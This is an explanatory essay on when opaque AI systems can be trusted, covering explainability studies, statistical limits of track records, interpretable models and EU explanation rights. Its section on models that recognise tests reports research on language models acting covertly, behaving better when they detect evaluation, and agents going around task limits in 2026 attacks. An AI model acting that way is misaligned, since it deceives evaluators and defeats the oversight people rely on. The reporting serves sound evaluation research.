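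Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge found a similar illusion about doctors in *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reports four experiments with 2,296 people in total. Participants thought they better understood how a doctor identifies skin cancer than how an algorithm does. Having to explain the process reduced their confidence in that understanding more for the doctor than for the algorithm.

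The researchers then showed some participants a short visual explanation of how the doctor or the algorithm reached a diagnosis. In one experiment, this raised participants' ratings of their understanding of the algorithm from 4.20 to 5.71 on a seven-point scale. It also removed a 0.57-point difference in their willingness to use the two. In another experiment, it reduced the difference in willingness from 1.08 points to 0.58. The explanation did not make people less willing to see a doctor.

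The effect also appeared in online advertisements for a skin cancer app. The click rate was 3.3% for an advertisement stating that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and 6.4% for one stating that it checks how similar moles are to cancerous ones in shape, size and colour. Clicking on an advertisement does not show that someone would rely on the app's diagnosis. The added detail also gave no information about how often the algorithm is wrong, so a company could use the same technique to sell an app that misses half of cancerous moles.

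### What the illusion cannot settle

These experiments help explain why people make stricter demands of algorithms, and they support the suspicion of Zerilli and colleagues that people overestimate human transparency. They do not show that the demands are mistaken, because people can hold a sound view for a poor reason. The arguments of Hill, and of Günther and Kasirzadeh, do not depend on this illusion. The design of the Boeing system, for example, was dangerous regardless of how well passengers thought they understood pilots.

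Someone who loses the illusion could also respond by demanding more transparency from people. A job applicant who realises she doesn't know how recruiters judge interviews might want them to write down their criteria before they watch the videos. It would be odd for her to worry less about the algorithm. Participants who had to explain how the algorithm judged interviews also rated their understanding of it lower, at 2.94 compared with 4.15.

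## When is it reasonable to trust a system that no one can fully explain?

A job applicant who understands neither the recruiter nor the algorithm may still have good reason to rely on one of them. People rely every day on pilots, medicines and lifts they cannot explain. Whether it is reasonable to rely on a neural network in the same way depends largely on how well its past performance predicts what it will do next.

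### Relying on a machine and trusting a person

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance with the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or owed them an apology, because he had never agreed to keep time for them.

Trusting someone in this fuller sense means expecting her to honour a commitment and holding her to account if she doesn't. A surgeon can lose her licence, pay damages and answer questions from a patient's family, but a network can't. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) therefore treats AI as a tool, so that trusting it is only a matter of predicting how it will behave. Shen adds that someone else often controls the tool. A patient who relies on a diagnostic program may also have to trust the company that sells it, whose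 interests may differ from hers, though a court can hold the company to account.

Trust is also different from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude, and a patient can fully trust a careless surgeon or have no trust in an excellent one. Making people trust a system more is therefore an improvement only if the system deserves that trust.

A system that performs well may still deserve only one kind of trust. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman found that the words people use about trust fall into two groups, one about performance (reliable, capable) and one about morals (sincere, ethical). *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) applies this distinction to a weapon that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but takes no account of civilians nearby. The weapon's record of hits can support trust in its performance, but it is no evidence about whether the weapon should have fired.

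Wood suggests that people who use opaque systems in war or medicine should think of themselves as handlers, like those who work with dogs. A handler gets to know the animal through training and remains responsible for what it does. But it is fair to blame the handler only if she could have foreseen the trouble.

### When a good record is enough

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors often cannot explain why the treatments they recommend work. Evidence that patients got better led doctors to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and to keep prescribing lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is uncertain. London makes this point in reply to critics of opaque medical AI, who often assume that doctors must be able to justify a recommendation by explaining why it works.

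A convincing explanation can also mislead. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats often come before sudden death. A large trial then found that two of these drugs made patients more likely to die, so testing the drugs was a better guide than the explanation of why they should work.

The comparison with medicines supports opaque models only if the models have been through similar trials, and in 2019 few had. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, the Harvard physician Isaac Kohane said that much of medicine is already a black box to doctors. He worried mainly that nobody really knew how well the new models worked, and he wanted hospitals to track how often they raised false alarms and how often they missed disease.

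The philosopher Juan Durán and colleagues base this position on a theory they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who reads 20 degrees on a reliable thermometer is justified in believing that this is the temperature, even if she doesn't know how thermometers work. Similarly, people can judge a computer program's reliability without following its individual steps, using evidence such as checks against known results, tests under varied conditions, its history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts in the field.

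An old difficulty for reliabilism is that the same process can be reliable or unreliable depending on how we describe it. Suppose a program reads 99% of X-rays correctly. If 95% of the X-rays are of adults, it could be right about 99.9% of those and only 82% of the children's (0.95 × 99.9 + 0.05 × 82 ≈ 99). A parent would then be wrong to rely on the 99% figure. A tester can report accuracy for adults and children separately, but only if she suspects that age matters.

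Shen goes further than Durán and argues that understanding a model's inner workings is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while being able to run it at will is both. If testers have plenty of examples of the cases the model will be used on, they can measure how often it fails. Otherwise they have to infer its behaviour from other evidence. Shen accepts that looking inside the model can help then, because it may take less data and because people cannot always specify in advance what they want. So the dispute is mostly about cases where the tests may not match how the model is used.

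### What a clean record proves

Even when the tests do match, they prove less than one might think. Suppose a model has passed 3,000 tests without a failure, and that the tests are independent and drawn at random from the cases it will meet. If its true failure rate is p, it has a chance of 1 − p of passing any one test, and its chance of passing them all is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

With p at 0.1%, this comes to about 0.05. A model that fails once in every 1,000 uses would therefore have a one in 20 chance of passing every test, and a model that fails more often would have a smaller chance. Statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a good estimate of this bound.

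| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But the 3,000 tests cannot rule out 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. To rule out more than one failure, the testers would need 30 million tests, three times the number of uses.

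How much a system's opacity matters depends on how much harm its failures could do. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the field grew up around low-stakes decisions, such as recognising handwriting or choosing advertisements. An error rate of 10,000 in 10 million would be excellent for choosing advertisements but unacceptable for prescribing drugs if each error were a fatal dose.

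Nobody tests a new doctor on 3,000 cases either, but she won't treat 10 million patients. Besides her exam results, her hospital has long experience of people with the same training, who have tended to make the same kinds of mistakes. A new model may have no such predecessors.

### A model that was right about the past

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But another model consisted of rules that people could read. According to one rule, asthma lowered a patient's risk, even though doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

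Rich Caruana and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which was so effective that these patients died less often than others. The rule that asthma patients had a lower risk of death was therefore true of the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients died, compared with 10% of other patients, but that 20% of asthma patients would have died without intensive care. A model that rated asthma patients as low-risk would be accurate when tested on past patients. If a hospital then sent them home, their death rate would rise to 20%.

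More tests on old records would not have revealed this. Anna Goldenberg, who was developing a model to predict cardiac arrest, described to Undark a kind of trial in which a model receives live data but clinicians don't see its predictions. That kind of trial would not have revealed it either, because doctors would have kept sending asthma patients to intensive care and the predictions would have kept looking right. A trial in which the model decided who went home would have exposed the problem, but patients might have died in it.

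The researchers chose not to use the neural network. It had probably learned the same pattern about asthma, and it might have learned others that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that doctors could read and edit, so doctors could remove asthma's effect on its predictions.

The researchers had tested how well the models predicted deaths under existing care, when the hospital needed to know what would happen if it changed that care. A defender of track records can correctly say that this was the wrong test. But the researchers discovered their mistake by reading a rule, and they needed someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma, because the rule would not have looked wrong to a programmer.

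The conditions in which a model is used can change for reasons unrelated to the model. A hospital may buy a new scanner, or a new disease may appear. Networks that have learned a shortcut, like the one that steered by roadside grass, are especially vulnerable to such changes.

### Copies that fail together

A hospital can ask for a second opinion. If three radiologists each missed 1% of tumours and made their mistakes independently, all three would miss only one tumour in a million. But three copies of a network that misses 1% of tumours would all miss the same 1%.

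Radiologists' mistakes are only partly independent, because some tumours are hard for anyone to see and doctors learn from the same textbooks. A second network from another company may repeat some of the first one's mistakes, since the striped patterns that image networks mistook for school buses also fooled networks trained on different data.

Identical copies can also fail at the same time. Ten thousand hospitals could use the same model for years with few problems, then all see it fail in the same week because a manufacturer has changed how its scanners process images. Their record would include millions of scans, but none from after the change. Correcting a bad habit in 10,000 radiologists might take years, whereas the developer could fix every copy of the model with one update, so it is especially important to notice the failures quickly.

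### Models that recognise a test

A test of a language model can reveal less if the model detects that it is being tested, just as a restaurant inspection reveals less if the kitchen staff know the date in advance. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding relevant information. In OpenAI's model o3, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test cases.

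But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore apply only to situations that look like tests.

This undermines the calculation above, and running more tests cannot fix it. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, then 30 million recognisable tests give no upper bound on its failures elsewhere. Internal readouts from Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that newer models still have this problem. Testers can make their tests more realistic, for instance by replaying records of real use. They can also try to suppress the internal pattern that represents being tested and run the test again, but this requires knowing something about the model's insides.

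A track record also doesn't show why a model acted as it did. Inquiries into the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked real computer systems needed evidence of why the agents did so, because the right fix depends on the cause. Clearer instructions may help if an agent misunderstood the limits of its task, but may not if it understood them and went around them. Thousands of earlier tasks without an incident would fit either explanation. Investigators might turn to a model's written reasoning, but this is harder to monitor in some newer models.

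### Models simple enough to read

One response to these problems is to avoid opaque models whenever a mistake would be serious. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers often assume a readable model would be less accurate and never try to build one. Rudin reports that simple and complex methods usually do about equally well on tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by reading its models to find errors in the data and then correcting them.

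Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. She says it is no more accurate than a model with three rules based on age and past crimes. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, and their mistakes are independent, 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, of the forms will contain at least one error. A judge who can't see how the score works may not know that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge, in which case she can't adjust for that.

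Rudin doesn't think a separate program that explains an opaque model solves the problem. If the explanation matched the model completely, it could replace the model. Otherwise, some of its explanations will be wrong, and the user won't know which ones.

This is a strong case against using opaque models for decisions like bail, where a short list of rules does as well. It is weaker for images and language. Rudin argues that developers can make image models partly readable without losing accuracy, but nobody has reduced translation to a short list of rules. She acknowledges that some high-stakes problem might require a complete black box, though she had not yet come across such a problem.

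### Do explanations improve people's judgement?

A readable model or a good explanation should help users notice when the model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's predictions and its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw the same predictions without the formula.

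Participants who saw a simple formula with two factors were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely. Near the end, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the formula corrected this price less than those who could not.

The researchers suspected the formula had distracted people from the unusual apartment. When they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the difference essentially disappeared. Participants who could see the formula also corrected mistakes better when they made their own estimates before seeing the model.

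These results are compatible with the asthma case. The participants were members of the public pricing one apartment after another, while the pneumonia researchers were studying the model before any hospital used it. A readable model may be more useful to someone who inspects it in advance than to someone who has to use it quickly.

Many earlier studies found that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these studies would have done even better alone. In one, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time by themselves and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. People could improve just by agreeing with the AI more often.

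Bansal and colleagues therefore gave 1,626 people tasks at which the AI was about as good as they were. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when the AI showed how confident it was. When it also highlighted the words behind its answer, they reached 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations tended to make people accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Book reviews were a partial exception, where explanations helped somewhat when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easy to see.

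*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. Bansal and colleagues did not test experts, so this may be true in medicine. But these explanations can also help clinicians justify bad decisions.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that a misleading explanation can make people much more willing to trust a model. They built a model for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender, and generated several explanations of it. Forty-one law students each saw either the model or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it. Only 9% of those who saw the model said they would, compared with 88% of those who saw an explanation that left out race and gender and mentioned previous time in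 jail and missed court dates instead.

The misleading explanation agreed with the model's predictions 98% of the time, which was possible because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race and gender. Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between them is very large.

Rudin describes the opposite mistake. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may depend on race only through its links with age and criminal history. Comparing predictions would not reveal either mistake. Finding out which facts a model uses requires looking inside it or changing one fact while keeping the others fixed.

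Supervisors also have to predict when a machine will fail, and people may be worse at this than at predicting other people. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) showed 119 participants partial recordings of spacecraft landings in a video game and asked them to predict whether each landing would succeed. The researchers chose recordings in which the AI and the human player succeeded equally often. Participants' predictions were about nine percentage points less accurate for the AI than for the human, but participants believed they had done equally well for both.

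The difference was about as large when participants did not know whether a person or the AI was flying, so the likely cause is the way the AI flew. It tended to come down outside the landing area and slide across the ground into it, while people usually steadied the craft above the target before descending. So people overestimate how well they understand one another, but some of their advantage in predicting people is real. Participants who were better at the game were more confident in their predictions, but no more accurate. This is a problem for Wood's proposal, because an experienced handler may feel sure that she would see a failure coming when she wouldn't.

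Studies with language models have found similar effects. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of its answers. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or its explanation was inconsistent. An explanation seems to help most when it gives readers something they can check.

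### What the people affected are owed

The arguments so far concern people who decide whether to use a system. A bank may be satisfied with a model that is right 99% of the time, but an applicant the model wrongly refuses may still feel entitled to know why.

One argument for such a right is that people subject to an important decision are entitled to due consideration, which means having the relevant facts about them taken into account and given proper weight. Suppose a parole board used shoe size to decide whom to release, and shoe size predicted reoffending very well. A prisoner with large feet could complain that the board had never really considered his case, even if it now made fewer mistakes than before. If a network made the decision and nobody knew what it depended on, he could not be assured that it was based on anything more relevant than shoe size.

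Critics reply that an accurate decision may be worth more to a prisoner than a considered one. If a board wrongly keeps 20 of every 100 harmless prisoners in jail and an opaque model would keep only five, using the board keeps 15 more harmless people in jail. A board's written reasons also don't prove that it considered the case properly. An auditor who can't follow the model's calculations can still change the relevant facts in a prisoner's file and see whether the model's answer changes.

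Even a full account of a system's calculations might leave out what matters most for deciding whether to trust it. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported that a program American hospitals used to select patients for extra care underestimated the needs of Black patients. The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. Someone could have understood exactly how the program predicted costs without realising that cost was a poor measure of need.

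These replies are persuasive only if the person affected could do nothing with an explanation, and often he could. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases the right on people's interest in being able to speak up for themselves within institutions that have power over them. A defendant who learns that his COMPAS score counted a conviction he never had can ask the court to correct the error. To do that, he needs to know which facts the system used and what difference they made.

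EU law takes a similar approach. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has let people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how much different personal data would have changed the result, much as the car insurer did when it told a driver about her night-time mileage.

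The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers cases where a person makes the final decision. If a decision based on certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, seriously affects someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation that made it must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU has postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027, so many people may not be able to use this right for some time.

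Neither law requires anyone to explain how a network's weights produced a result. A company using a neural network could meet the Court's standard by testing how the network's answer changes with the applicant's data, but not by asking a chatbot to write a plausible reason, because the explanation has to describe what happened. An applicant who received only the letter would have trouble telling which method the company had used.
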